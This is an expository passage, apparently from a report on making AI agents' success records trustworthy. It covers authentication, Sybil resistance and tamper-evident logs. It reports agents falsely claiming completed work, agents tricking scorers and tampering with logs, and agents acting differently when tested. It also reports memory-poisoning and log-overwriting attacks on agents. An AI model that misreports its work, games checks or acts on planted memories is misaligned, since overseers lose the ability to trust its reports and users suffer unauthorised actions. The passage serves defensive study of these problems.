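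An enrolled desk must then show that it holds its key, without sending the key where an eavesdropper could copy it. A *message authentication code* does this. The desk and the store both know the key *K*. The desk computes a short tag from the key and the message *m*, and sends the message with the tag. The store computes the tag again from its own copy of the key and accepts the message only if the two tags match. HMAC, a widely used method, builds the tag from an ordinary hash function *H*:

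$$\text{tag} = H\big((K \oplus p_1)\,\|\,H((K \oplus p_2)\,\|\,m)\big)$$

Here ∥ joins two pieces of data end to end, and ⊕ combines the key bit by bit with one of two fixed patterns, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The formula uses a key because anyone can compute a plain hash of the message. It hashes twice because, with common hash functions such as SHA-256, a single hash of the key and message together would let someone who sees one valid tag work out the tag for a longer message that begins the same way, without knowing the key.

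The tag stops impostors and exposes any change to the message on its way to the store, but it protects only the fields used to compute it. If the desk computes the tag from the result alone, an attacker can move a valid "correct" and its tag to a different order. The fields also need clear boundaries. Order 1182 with a refund of £40 and order 118 with a refund of £240 both become 118240 if a program joins the numbers without a separator, so one tag would fit both. Since the desk and the store hold the same key, either could have produced a given tag, so it can't be used to settle a later dispute between them.

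A copied report still has a valid tag, so an attacker could submit it again. To prevent such replays, the desk gives each report a number that it never reuses, called a *nonce*. The store keeps a list of the nonces it has accepted and rejects any report that repeats one. The tag must cover the nonce, or an attacker could replace it. To keep the list from growing forever, each report can also carry a timestamp, so that the store can reject reports older than, say, a week and delete their nonces. Sharif's framework would give every operation by an agent its own signature, nonce and timestamp.

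For this to work, the store has to check and record the nonce in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of a report that arrive together can both pass before the nonce is on the list. The desk's software also has to resend the same nonce when it retries after a timeout. If it makes a new one for each attempt, the store will treat a retry as a new report and count the same refund twice.

Nonces don't stop reports about refunds that never took place, but the gateway can, because every payment passes through it. When it lets a payment through, it issues an action number and records which agent, build and order the number belongs to. The desk has to quote that number in its report. The store looks up the number and rejects the report if the gateway never issued it. The store also takes the agent's name from the gateway's entry instead of from the report, so nobody can credit one agent with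 another's work. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), a design for markets where AI agents pay each other, uses receipts in the same way. It issues a receipt when it admits a payment, and the parties tie their feedback to that receipt.

ERC-8004 lets reviewers attach a proof of payment but does not verify it, so somebody else has to check it. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the records that declared such a proof, the same share as among records that offered no evidence. On Ethereum, only 40 records declared a payment or a task, and flagged reviewers wrote all of them.

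The store should also count only one outcome per action number. A second report for the same refund can correct the first but not add to the total. This rule catches a retry with a fresh nonce, and it would have caught the reviewer on Base who left 1,181 feedback records for a single agent. Together with the action numbers, it keeps the window from holding more outcomes than the agent has made refunds, so an attacker can no longer add 48 successes in an afternoon unless the agent really made 48 refunds.

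Someone who steals the desk's key can still decide the recorded outcome of real refunds that are waiting for a report. If the shop makes ten refunds a day and a parcel takes five days to arrive, about 50 refunds are waiting at a time, which is enough to fill the window. The shop can limit the damage by replacing keys regularly. When it learns of a theft, it can withdraw the key, discard the reports made with that key since the theft, and run the rule again.

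Last, the shop can check that the money moved. An action number shows that the gateway let a payment through, but the bank may have refused it afterwards. The shop can match each number against the payment company's own list of completed refunds, but only if the action number is sent with the payment. Otherwise the payment alone may not show which agent earned it, as happened with ERC-8004. Of the 669 feedback records on Base that gave an x402 payment reference, 668 led to one shared account that holds money for many jobs.

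A real payment proves less when both ends belong to the same person. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, a reputation system for services that AI agents buy, set out what it costs a forger to create a payment of *w* when the network charges a fee of ε:

$$\text{cost} = \begin{cases} \varepsilon & \text{if the forger controls the recipient} \\ w + \varepsilon & \text{if somebody else does} \end{cases}$$

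A forger can therefore pay a million dollars to another of their own accounts and lose only the fee. The shop has the same weakness, because the agent's vendor could repeatedly buy goods, return them in perfect condition and collect a correct refund, losing only the postage. The resulting records would pass every check above.

### Why an open system cannot rule out Sybil identities

All these checks depend on the list of enrolled sources. A market that anyone may join has no such list, and no scoring formula can fully replace it. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a paper on networks of computers that rely on one another, showed that without a central authority one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that all participants have about equal resources.

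In a related result, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no *symmetric* reputation function can resist Sybil identities. As Traupman explains, a function is symmetric if scores stay the same when participants swap names, so it uses only the pattern of who rated whom. A forger can create one fake account for every real participant and make the fakes rate each other exactly as the real participants did. The best-rated agent then has a fake twin with identical ratings from a matching set of raters, and the function must give both the same score. A function that gave everyone the same score regardless of ratings would avoid this problem, but it would be useless.

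Enrolment solves the problem if the enrolling body gives each person or organisation exactly one identity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends at most one root credential per person, with every agent's identity tied to a verified person or organisation. This is easy for the shop, which has one returns desk at a known location, but much harder for a worldwide registry. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, preventing anyone from enrolling twice requires a manual or in-person check in practice, which is costly and slow in a large system. The enrolling body must also find and revoke lost and stolen identities.

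A system without enrolment can instead make false identities expensive. At ERC-8004's median prices, 48 false records cost $2.64 on Ethereum and 13 cents on Base. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends that the cost of influencing a score rise with the value that depends on the score, for instance by requiring a deposit that a reviewer forfeits after losing a dispute. It also recommends limiting influence by funding group instead of by address, and extending the ban on self-rating to every wallet that shares the owner's funding source. An owner could still evade that ban by funding each wallet from a different source, but this would take more effort than evading the ban does now.

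Easily created identities also let an agent abandon a bad record. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can cheat once, drop its name and return under a new one. In the model, reputation keeps the agent honest only if its loss from cheating is large enough relative to its gain. The loss consists of the future business its good name would have brought, any deposit it forfeits, and the cost of starting again. Starting every new agent at the lowest level, as AWS's scheme does, slows the restart. Deposits also help, but Gatta and colleagues note that they raise the cost of honest work.

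A third approach uses asymmetric scores, which start from a particular participant and follow that participant's connections outwards. Cheng and Friedman found conditions under which such scores can resist Sybil identities. Anduin uses this approach to rate an unfamiliar service for a given buyer. It looks at services the buyer already pays, then at other customers of those services, and then at what else those customers pay for. Fake customers do not affect the rating until they spend money at a business the buyer already uses, and the forger does not get that money back. In Anduin's strictest version, a service's rating cannot exceed the total that the buyer has paid to the businesses it already uses.

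Ramji and colleagues tested the system on 66 million payments by agents, with simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers. With the version that best predicted buyers' choices, a successful attack cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, about 23 times as much as with the usual method of recommending what similar customers bought. But the average buyer in the data spent only about $37 over 157 days, and a fifth of that is around $7.50. The system also assumes that the forger owns none of the businesses the buyer already pays, and it measures custom, which is only indirect evidence of good work.

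AgentValve allows for Sybil identities and limits how much they can take. Each participant sets how much it will risk on those it deals with directly, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these limits can cover it. Suppose honest agents extend two limits of $10 each to accounts that a forger controls. The forger can add 10,000 more accounts and have them vouch for each other for any amount, but honest agents never have more than $20 at risk with the whole group at once. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, losses stayed within the limit. However, admitting a common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents, and the median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent.

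## Authentic reports that are false

The returns desk opens the parcel for order 1182, finds it empty and reports "correct". The report has a valid tag, a fresh nonce and an action number that the gateway issued, so the store accepts it and the agent gains a success it did not earn. Authentication shows who made the report, but not whether the clerk looked in the parcel, typed the right code or took money from the agent's vendor.

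It does help afterwards. Once the shop discovers one false report, it knows which desk sent it and can recheck that desk's other reports.

Many organisations have nothing like a returns desk and rely instead on the agent's own report, another AI model, an automated test or a human reviewer.

### Agents that report on their own work

An agent's report of its own success is easy to collect but often wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has refunded $686 to their card when the airline's database has no record of a refund. Advani calls this a *false success*. To count false successes, Advani used two sets of tests in which a program checks the final state of the affected system. One simulates customer service and uses agents from eight model families. The other covers personal apps for tasks such as shopping and payments,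 and uses four older models.

Other researchers have studied longer tasks. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, 1,140 times in all, and used the logs to see which files each agent had opened. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and programming agents against the records of the work. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) covers agents that use websites, on tasks the researchers made harder by interfering with the site's behaviour.

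| Study | Work | What counts as a false report | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Real programming | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37% of all reports |
| Smyth and colleagues | File reviews | Claiming a full review, or not mentioning the gap | 80% of incomplete reviews |
| Advani | Airline and retail service | Claiming a completed action | 45–48% of failures |
| Advani | Personal apps | Recording the task as a success | 76% of failures |
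| *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks* | Websites with obstacles | Declaring the task complete | 54–85% of the runs that four agents declared complete |

These percentages can't be used to rank the agents because they are shares of different things. Yang and colleagues counted all reports, including those on successful work, and treated a claim as unfaithful if it went beyond the evidence, even if it might have been true. Smyth and colleagues designed their reviews to be long and demanding, so their rate may not apply to a task as short as a refund. They also leniently gave an agent credit for a whole file if it had read a single line found only in that file.

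Advani's figures are the easiest to apply to the shop, whose agent gets 10% of its refunds wrong. If the agent recorded its own results and reported 45% of its failures as successes, its recorded success rate would settle at 94.5%, just under the shop's threshold. If it reported 76% of them as successes, the rate would settle at 97.6%, and the agent would usually qualify.

When agents are wrong about their own work, they mostly mistake failure for success. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test in which models control robots, the model Astra correctly reported 54 of its 55 successes but only 14 of its 20 failures. One set-up of the model Opus correctly reported 14 of its 38 failures, and another reported 12 of 41. These errors do not cancel out over a long record, because nearly all of them raise the score.

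Two of the agent designs in Advani's personal-app data recorded "success" every time they finished, regardless of the outcome. Advani left both designs out of the count. An organisation that stored those entries would have an authentic, spotless record with no information about how well the agents worked.

Smyth and colleagues found that when models skipped files, the more capable ones in a family were about as likely as the others to hide it. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

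Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, though their experiment did not test this. If the person or program grading an agent during training sees only its final message, a confident message earns the same reward whether or not the agent did the work, and admitting the work wasn't done may earn less. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model, then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

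Years earlier, theorists described a more direct form of the problem called *reward tampering*, in which a system trained to earn a reward interferes with whatever computes the reward instead of doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation with the research group Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that agents in the evaluation tried to trick the scorer and tamper with logs.

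### AI models as judges

An organisation can ask a second AI model to read a transcript of the agent's work and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani gave customer-service transcripts to five such judges and measured how well they told false successes from real ones. The best judge scored 0.64, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help.

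The judges gave too much weight to confident language. When Advani compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted, the judges tended to rate the false successes as more complete, though the tasks in both groups had failed. An autonomy rule that relied on these judges would favour an agent that hid its failures over an equally unreliable agent that admitted them.

Those five judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and a newer model does much better at a related task. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether it could find any unfaithful claims in a report, and let it search the record of the agent's work. It scored about 80% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Their own detector scored 93%. It uses the same model but has it check the report claim by claim, with a list of the ways such claims tend to go wrong.

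Both methods used human annotators' conclusions from the agent's records as the correct answers, so the detector is good at catching reports that contradict those records. But if the records themselves are wrong, for example because a payment system returned a success message for a failed refund, the report will match the records and the detector will find nothing.

### Automatic tests

A program that checks the result is unaffected by confident language, but it checks only what somebody wrote it to check. Suppose the shop tests each refund by confirming that £40 reached the customer. Order 1182 passes, and the test's report is authentic and accurate. The shop would still be wrong to record the refund as correct, because the returned parcel was empty.

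Published tests of agents show the same gap. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who examined runs that a customer-service benchmark had scored as successes. In 27–78% of them, the agent left the database in the right state but broke the required procedure, for instance by skipping a policy check.

Agents often mark work as complete when nobody has tested it. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 real sessions with programming agents. The agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code, and for 186 of them (58%), no check took place between the edit and the mark. The work may have been fine, but an organisation that recorded all 322 as successes would have evidence for fewer than half of them.

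### Reviewers who stop checking

A careful person can notice things that no test covers, such as a return that follows every rule and still looks like fraud. But it is hard to tell whether the person is still being careful. Weber and Taneja concede that the correction rate in the Digital Apprentice cannot show this.

That rate is the product of two numbers that the record does not separate:

$$\text{correction rate} = \text{share of outputs that are wrong} \times \text{share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches}$$

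A recorded error rate of 5% could come from an agent that is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer who catches every error, or from an agent that is wrong 25% of the time and a reviewer who catches one error in five.

Requiring the correction rate to fall over time doesn't remove the ambiguity. In the earlier example, a skill qualified for promotion after 6, 4, 3 and 1 corrections in successive windows. If the agent had made six errors in every window, a reviewer who grew bored and caught all six at first, then four, then three, then one would have produced the same record.

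AWS's scheme has a similar weakness. Operators' rejections lower the cap on an agent's safety measure, so an operator who approves everything without reading it leaves the cap at 100.

The more people have to review, the greater the pressure on them to approve. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that constant approval requests produce fatigue and superficial consent. They cite earlier research in which people accepted a machine's recommendation when checking it took more effort than relying on it. Weber and Taneja's answer is to monitor the reviewer's engagement as well as the agent's work.

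A dishonest reviewer, like a tired one, leaves a record that omits some of the agent's failures, but the dishonest reviewer chooses which ones to omit. A manager who wants the agent promoted can correct trivial mistakes to appear diligent and approve only the failures that would prevent the promotion.

### Reading the outcome from the affected system

An organisation can avoid some of these problems by getting the outcome from the system the agent was supposed to change. For the payment, that means checking the payment company's own list. How well this works depends a good deal on the details of the check.

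In one of the browser tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. It submitted the return and received a message, forged by the researchers, that the request had succeeded. The agent declared the task finished without looking up the order's status. A program that recorded the site's reply as the outcome would have made the same mistake. A program that checks the outcome has to look up the order's status afterwards over its own connection, because anything that can falsify replies on the agent's connection can also falsify them for a program that shares it.

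A request to change something is even weaker evidence. Khan and Kumar K S found that only 40 (1.1%) of the 3,548 file changes requested in their sessions never succeeded. But software that logged each change when the agent requested it would have recorded all 40 as done.

Advani's results suggest that false successes may be less common when someone other than the agent can check the affected system. In the simulated airline and shop, only the agent could change the records. In a third setting, a telephone company, the simulated customer could check the state of the service independently, and false successes fell to 3% of failures. Advani does not claim that the customer's access caused the drop. Only one setting gave the customer this access, it produced just 15 false successes, and its tasks differed from the others in many ways.

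The method can't check some outcomes because no system stores them. The payment company can confirm that the customer got £40, but someone has to open the parcel to find out whether the customer should have got it.

### What agreement between two sources is worth

The shop might therefore ask two sources to report on each refund and count it as correct only if both report that it was. This helps less if the two sources tend to miss the same errors.

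Take 1,000 refunds, of which 100 are wrong. Each source misses a share *e* of the wrong refunds and reports them as correct. Let *c* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both sources always miss the same refunds. The probability that both miss a given wrong refund is

$$m = e^2 + c\,e(1-e)$$

Suppose *e* is 0.2, and that neither source ever rejects a correct refund.

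| Sources | Wrong refunds that pass | All refunds that pass | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |
| Two, independent misses | 4 | 904 | 0.4% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 12 | 912 | 1.3% |
| Two, identical misses | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |

If the two sources miss errors independently, the second source removes four fifths of the false successes. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, it removes two fifths. If their misses are identical, it removes none, even though the shop now has twice as many signatures. If the vendor has bribed both sources, all 100 wrong refunds can pass.

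These errors directly affect promotions. With an accurate record, the shop's agent has about an 11% chance of reaching 48 successes out of 50 by luck. If the record relies on one source that misses a fifth of the agent's failures, the recorded success rate is 92%, and that chance rises to about 23%.

Sources can share errors by accident. Two clerks may both rely on the customer's photograph instead of the parcel. Two AI judges may come from the same underlying model, or one may be shown the other's verdict before giving its own. Even quite different methods can overlap. Advani compared the best AI judge with a simple program that searches for telltale words, and their scores had a correlation of 0.41. That figure covers all their scores, not just their misses, so it isn't a value for *c*. Combining the two was only slightly better than using the program alone, scoring 0.855 instead of 0.834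 on the same scale as before.

Requiring two reports also makes a good agent more likely to miss the threshold. Suppose each source wrongly rejects 2% of correct refunds, independently of the other. An agent that makes no mistakes has a 92% chance of getting at least 48 approvals in a given window of 50 refunds if one source judges it, but only 68% if both must approve. The shop can avoid most of this drop by sending disagreements to a third check instead of counting them as failures.

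### Planted cases and random re-review

To find out how much a source misses, the shop needs some cases where it already knows the answer. It could post itself an empty parcel under an invented customer's name and see what the desk reports. Weber and Taneja recommend periodic checks like this for reviewers.

AWS tests the agent by adding a small share of artificial requests, which it calls honeypots, to the agent's normal work. Each has a known correct response. The system checks which tools the agent used and in what order, because the wording of answers varies too much for an exact comparison. The results are kept out of the production metrics. If the shop counted planted refunds in its window of 50, whoever chose them could raise or lower the agent's level by picking easy or hard cases.

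A planted case also needs testing before use, since a reviewer may miss an obscure one even after reading the evidence. Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model shown only the relevant files found each planted defect, stopped reporting it once they had removed it, and needed every file they had listed to find it. In the full reviews, agents reported 83% of the defects when they had read all the evidence and 2% when they had not. A missed defect was therefore a good sign that the agent had not read all the evidence.

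The shop needs many planted errors to show that a reviewer is reliable. A reviewer who misses a fifth of all errors still has an 11% chance of catching ten out of ten. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer misses no more than 5%, the shop needs 59 planted errors with no misses. The calculation is the same as for the agent's own success rate. At one planted error for every 50 real refunds and ten refunds a day, the test takes 295 days. If the shop gives the same planted errors to two sources, it can also estimate *c* by counting how many both miss.

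Planted cases stop working when someone recognises them. A dishonest clerk who spots the invented customer will report that parcel truthfully and lie about others. An AI agent may likewise behave differently when it infers that someone is testing it.

In random re-review, a second reviewer examines a random sample of the refunds that the desk reported as correct. These are real cases, so the desk has no test cases to recognise. The desk must file about three false reports in every 50 refunds to keep the 90% agent promoted. If the shop re-examines 10% of the "correct" reports and the second reviewer always finds the truth, there is a 73% chance that all three false reports go undetected. Over 300 refunds there are 18 false reports, and the chance that they all go undetected falls to 15%.

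The shop must choose which reports to check after the desk has submitted them, or the clerk will know which ones will be checked and can be honest only in those. The second reviewer shouldn't see the desk's verdict before reaching their own. The shop also has to preserve the evidence, because once the desk has put the goods back on the shelf, a second reviewer has only the desk's own notes and photographs to go on.

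### Stating how independent each source is

Public descriptions of agent systems rarely contain enough detail to judge how independent a check is of the agent. Shi and DiFranzo examined 46 research papers and 17 engineering, security and policy documents, which they chose for being detailed. Of these 63 descriptions, 37 clearly showed how the system recorded the agent's actions, but only four clearly showed whether the *validator*, the person or program that decides if the work is acceptable, was independent of the agent. Some of the other systems may have independent validators that their makers did not describe, but an outsider could not tell from the descriptions.

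The shop could publish a statement like this one with its autonomy rule:

| Source | Evidence | What it shares with the agent | Who gains from a report of "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Its own transcript | Everything | The vendor |
| AI judge | The agent's transcript | The transcript, perhaps the model | The vendor, if it runs the judge |
| Manager | The agent's summary | The summary | The manager, who saves time |
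| Payment check | The payment company's list | Nothing | Nobody |
| Returns desk | The opened parcel | Nothing | Nobody, unless someone pays the clerk |

The agent, the judge and the manager all depend on the agent's account of what happened, so one false line in it could mislead all three, and their agreement deserves little more weight than a single report. The payment check and the returns desk are independent of the agent, but they verify different things, so neither can replace the other. A sensible rule would count a refund as correct only when the payment company's list shows the right amount and the desk has found the right goods.

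## Altered records and append-only logs

The returns desk opens another parcel, finds it empty and this time reports "incorrect". The report passes every check, and the store saves it as record 17 of the 50 in the agent's window. Anyone with write access to the shop's data can then tamper with the record, without forging a message or needing a dishonest clerk.

The obvious way to alter a success record is to edit the stored results, and three edits would promote the shop's agent. Someone can also change the order of the results without editing any of them. If they change the dates on the agent's five failures so that these become its oldest records instead of its newest, the number of correct refunds it still needs for promotion falls from 48 to three.

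Scores that drop sharply after failures also depend on the order of the records. Under Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's formula, a new agent with 79 normal actions followed by one anomaly ends with a score of 0.64, too low to send money under their sample bank policy. If the anomaly comes first, the same 80 records produce a score of 0.80, which is high enough.

If the shop saves the calculated score in a table for the gateway to read, someone can change it from 90% to 96% with a single edit, leaving all 50 records unaltered. Recomputing the score from the records reveals that edit, provided the records are accurate.

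### False memories of past refunds

Some agents also keep notes for themselves. OpenClaw writes what it learns about its owner's habits into a memory file and loads the file at the start of each session. An autonomy rule would not normally use these notes, but they can affect whether the agent treats a request as routine or asks first.

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker alters such notes. They connected OpenClaw to a Gmail account, local files and Stripe's payment service in test mode, so no real money moved. They tried to cause 12 harmful outcomes with each of four models, first with the agent's stored files intact and then after altering its knowledge, its identity settings or its add-on skills. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

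One of the 12 outcomes was a batch of unauthorised refunds. With its memory intact, the agent treated the batch as a serious financial step and asked for confirmation. Once its memory described a refund habit that had never existed, the agent issued the refunds without asking, after only a casual request in a later session.

| Model | Harmful actions, files intact | Harmful actions, false knowledge added |
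|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% |

These figures cover all 12 outcomes. Half of the false-knowledge cases used the memory file and half used the current conversation. The exact rates are dated because newer models have replaced all four. But Wang and colleagues argue that the weakness comes from the design, because an agent that learns by editing its own files can also learn something false.

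They also tried telling the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. This cut the success rate of false changes from 87% to 5% on average, but it also cut the rate for legitimate updates from 100% to about 6%, so the agent almost stopped learning.

In the shop, a false memory can't promote the agent, because the gateway doesn't use the agent's memory and would still hold the refunds for the manager. The danger is greater where the agent decides when to ask for approval, because its memory file then works as an unofficial success record, with no source that anyone could check. A program outside the agent could at least easily disprove a false memory of routinely issuing refunds by checking the payment company's list of past refunds.

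### Logs that an add-on can overwrite

Official logs are often poorly protected too. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, surveyed OpenClaw-type agents in May 2026 and found that most keep their log in a simple text file, which malicious skills or tools can overwrite. Operating systems solved much of this problem long ago. Linux, for instance, can mark a file so that programs can add lines but not change existing ones.

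Pirch and colleagues then attacked four popular agents, running each in its own virtual machine and using the underlying operating system to detect forbidden file changes. An attacker who could only send the agent messages was able to tamper with the log files of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, but not Nanobot. IronClaw and NemoClaw were both built with security in mind, so hardening an agent doesn't necessarily protect its log. The tests used recommended default settings, and an expert might have configured the agents more safely.

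Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the agent's *runtime*, the program that runs the model and its tools, should be able to write to the log, and that the storage should be append-only or reveal tampering. The runtime is not independent enough of the agent to write outcome records, so the shop's record store should accept entries from the returns desk and give the agent's software no write access.

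### What changes when someone edits record 17

Restricting write access still leaves the people and programs that have it. An *append-only log* is a store to which entries can be added but not changed or removed without detection. The usual starting point is a *hash chain*. Let *r*ᵢ be record number *i*, *H* a hash function, ∥ the joining of two pieces of data, and *h*₀ an agreed starting value. The store computes

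$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

and saves *h*ᵢ beside the record. Each hash depends on the record and on the hash before it, and so on every earlier record.

Suppose an administrator changes record 17 from "incorrect" to "correct" in the shop's 50 records.

| What the administrator changes | What a check of the chain finds |
|---|---|
| Record 17 | Record 17 does not produce the saved *h*₁₇ |
| Record 17 and *h*₁₇ | The new *h*₁₇ and record 18 do not produce the saved *h*₁₈ |
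| Record 17 and all 34 hashes from *h*₁₇ to *h*₅₀ | Nothing |

Swapping two records or deleting one from the middle breaks the chain in the same way. Deleting the newest record does not, because the first 49 records and their hashes already form a valid chain.

Chaining records takes very little time. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control system for AI agents, also called Faramesh, that chains a record of each decision to allow, refuse or postpone an action. Each record holds the policy version, the decision, the time, and hashes of the requested action, the system's state and the previous record. On an ordinary developer's computer, saving a decision typically took 0.71 milliseconds.

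The last row of the table shows the serious weakness. Because the formula contains no secret, anyone who can write to the whole log can recompute 34 hashes in well under a second and produce a new chain as valid as the old one.

Signatures help only if the person rewriting the log lacks the key. If the store signs the log, an administrator with access to the store's key can sign the new version. If the desk's reports carry a message authentication code, the administrator can use the store's copy of the key to make a valid code for a report of "correct". If the desk uses a digital signature instead, the administrator can't change its report, but can remove record 17 and rebuild the chain without it. The shop would notice the missing record only if it kept a separate count of its refunds.

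*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case of this kind. A firm's agent log is signed and chained, and it passes every check. The log shows three outgoing emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have bypassed the log, another person may have used the account, or someone may have deleted the entry and rebuilt the chain. Unless an outsider holds a summary of the log, no one can tell from the log which of these happened.

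### Checkpoints and Merkle trees

A *checkpoint* is a signed summary of a log's whole contents at one moment, kept by someone other than the log's operator. Each night, the shop could send an outside auditor a checkpoint containing *h*₅₀, the number of records and the time. An administrator who later edits record 17 can rebuild the chain, but it will end in a different *h*₅₀ from the one the auditor has. The auditor can also compare the number of records. If the log held 50 on Monday and holds 49 on Tuesday, somebody has removed a record.

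Checkpoints protect only what was in the log when the operator made them. The shop's agent makes ten refunds a day and gets about one wrong, so an administrator could change each day's failure before the nightly checkpoint without contradicting any checkpoint. To guard against this, the store can give the desk a signed receipt as soon as it accepts a report. The desk can later use the receipt to check that the log contains the report unchanged.

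With a plain hash chain, that check is slow. To show that record 17 is part of a log of a million records, the store must supply everything needed to recompute the chain from record 17 to the end. A *Merkle tree* arranges the hashes so that the proof stays short. The store hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the *root*, remains. The operator signs the root as the checkpoint.

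For a log of eight records, write *h*₁₂ for the hash of the pair *h*₁ and *h*₂, and so on up the tree. An *inclusion proof* for record 3 consists of three hashes: *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. The desk computes *h*₃ from its own copy of the record and then works upwards:

$$h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4), \quad h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \| h_{34}), \quad \text{root} = H(h_{1234} \| h_{5678})$$

If the result equals the signed root, record 3 is in the log unchanged. (Real systems add a different prefix when hashing a record than when hashing a pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.)

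Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records and adds one hash to the proof. For a million records (about 2²⁰), the proof needs 20 hashes, which take 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach (2009) developed tree-based logs of this kind in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. To prove that one event was in a log of 80 million, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes, while their tree needed three kilobytes.

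A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log only adds to an older one. Suppose the auditor has the root from when the log held six records, and it now holds eight. The store sends *h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈. The auditor checks that the first two hash to the old root and that all three produce the new one:

$$\text{old root} = H(h_{1234} \| h_{56}), \qquad \text{new root} = H\big(h_{1234} \| H(h_{56} \| h_{78})\big)$$

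Both can hold only if the first six records are the same and in the same order. The auditor doesn't need to see the records, so the shop can prove that it hasn't rewritten its history while keeping its customers' orders private. But the shop should add a random value to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who knows the order number could hash it with "correct" and with "incorrect" and see which hash matches.

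### One log, two versions

A dishonest operator can keep two versions of the log. The operator shows the gateway a version in which record 17 is a success, so the gateway promotes the agent, and shows the auditor a version that still contains the failure. Each version has its own signed roots, and all its inclusion and consistency proofs verify against them, so neither the gateway nor the auditor can detect this *split view* alone.

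They can discover it by comparing checkpoints. Two different roots for the same number of records, both with the operator's signature, cannot come from one log. The pair is also good evidence against the operator, who would have to explain how both were signed with the same key.

The gateway can require independent *witnesses* to sign each checkpoint before it accepts one, instead of relying on readers to compare checkpoints. A witness signs only if a consistency proof shows that the new checkpoint extends the last one it signed. If there are *n* witnesses and the gateway requires *k* signatures, two conflicting checkpoints can both qualify only if at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses sign both. With five witnesses and four required signatures, at least three witnesses would have to be dishonest or broken. Requiring all five signatures would be stricter, but one offline witness would then stop every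 update.

### Certificate Transparency

The web has used logs like these for more than a decade. When a browser connects to a website, it checks a *certificate*, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's public key. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued a false certificate for Google's sites. Browsers accepted it because it had a genuine DigiNotar signature.

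Certificate Transparency makes such certificates visible. A certificate authority submits each certificate to public logs built as Merkle trees, and each log returns a signed receipt that commits the log to adding the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. Chrome and Safari reject a public certificate that lacks receipts from at least two logs. Site owners, or services working for them, read the logs and look for certificates the owners never requested. In 2015, Google found one for google.com, issued by an authority that the security company Symantec owned.

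The current specification is RFC 9162, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, which the IETF published in December 2021 to replace RFC 6962 from 2013. Both have experimental status. Most of the web never moved to version 2.0, and working logs either still use the 2013 formats or have adopted the Static CT API, a newer community specification for publishing the same kind of tree as ordinary files.

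The system has the same gap as the shop's auditor. RFC 9162 explains that clients can catch a split view by comparing signed roots, but doesn't specify how they should compare them. Browsers mostly trust the receipts and don't ask for proofs at each visit.

The parallel with agents is close, since the returns desk corresponds to the certificate authority and the gateway to the browser. But certificates are public even without a log, and refund records aren't. Millions of site owners also have a reason to look for false certificates in their own names. If nobody has a reason to read an agent's log, its proofs may go unchecked for years.

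### Keys that erase themselves, and storage that cannot be rewritten

An older design protects earlier records from an intruder who arrives later. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, considered a machine that must keep a log but might fall to an attacker at any time. The machine and a trusted second computer start with the same secret key *K*₁. In a simplified form, the machine then protects each hash in its chain with a tag and changes the key after every record:

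$$\text{tag}_i = \text{MAC}_{K_i}(h_i), \qquad K_{i+1} = H(K_i)$$

It erases each old key once it has the new one. Logs built this way are *forward-secure*.

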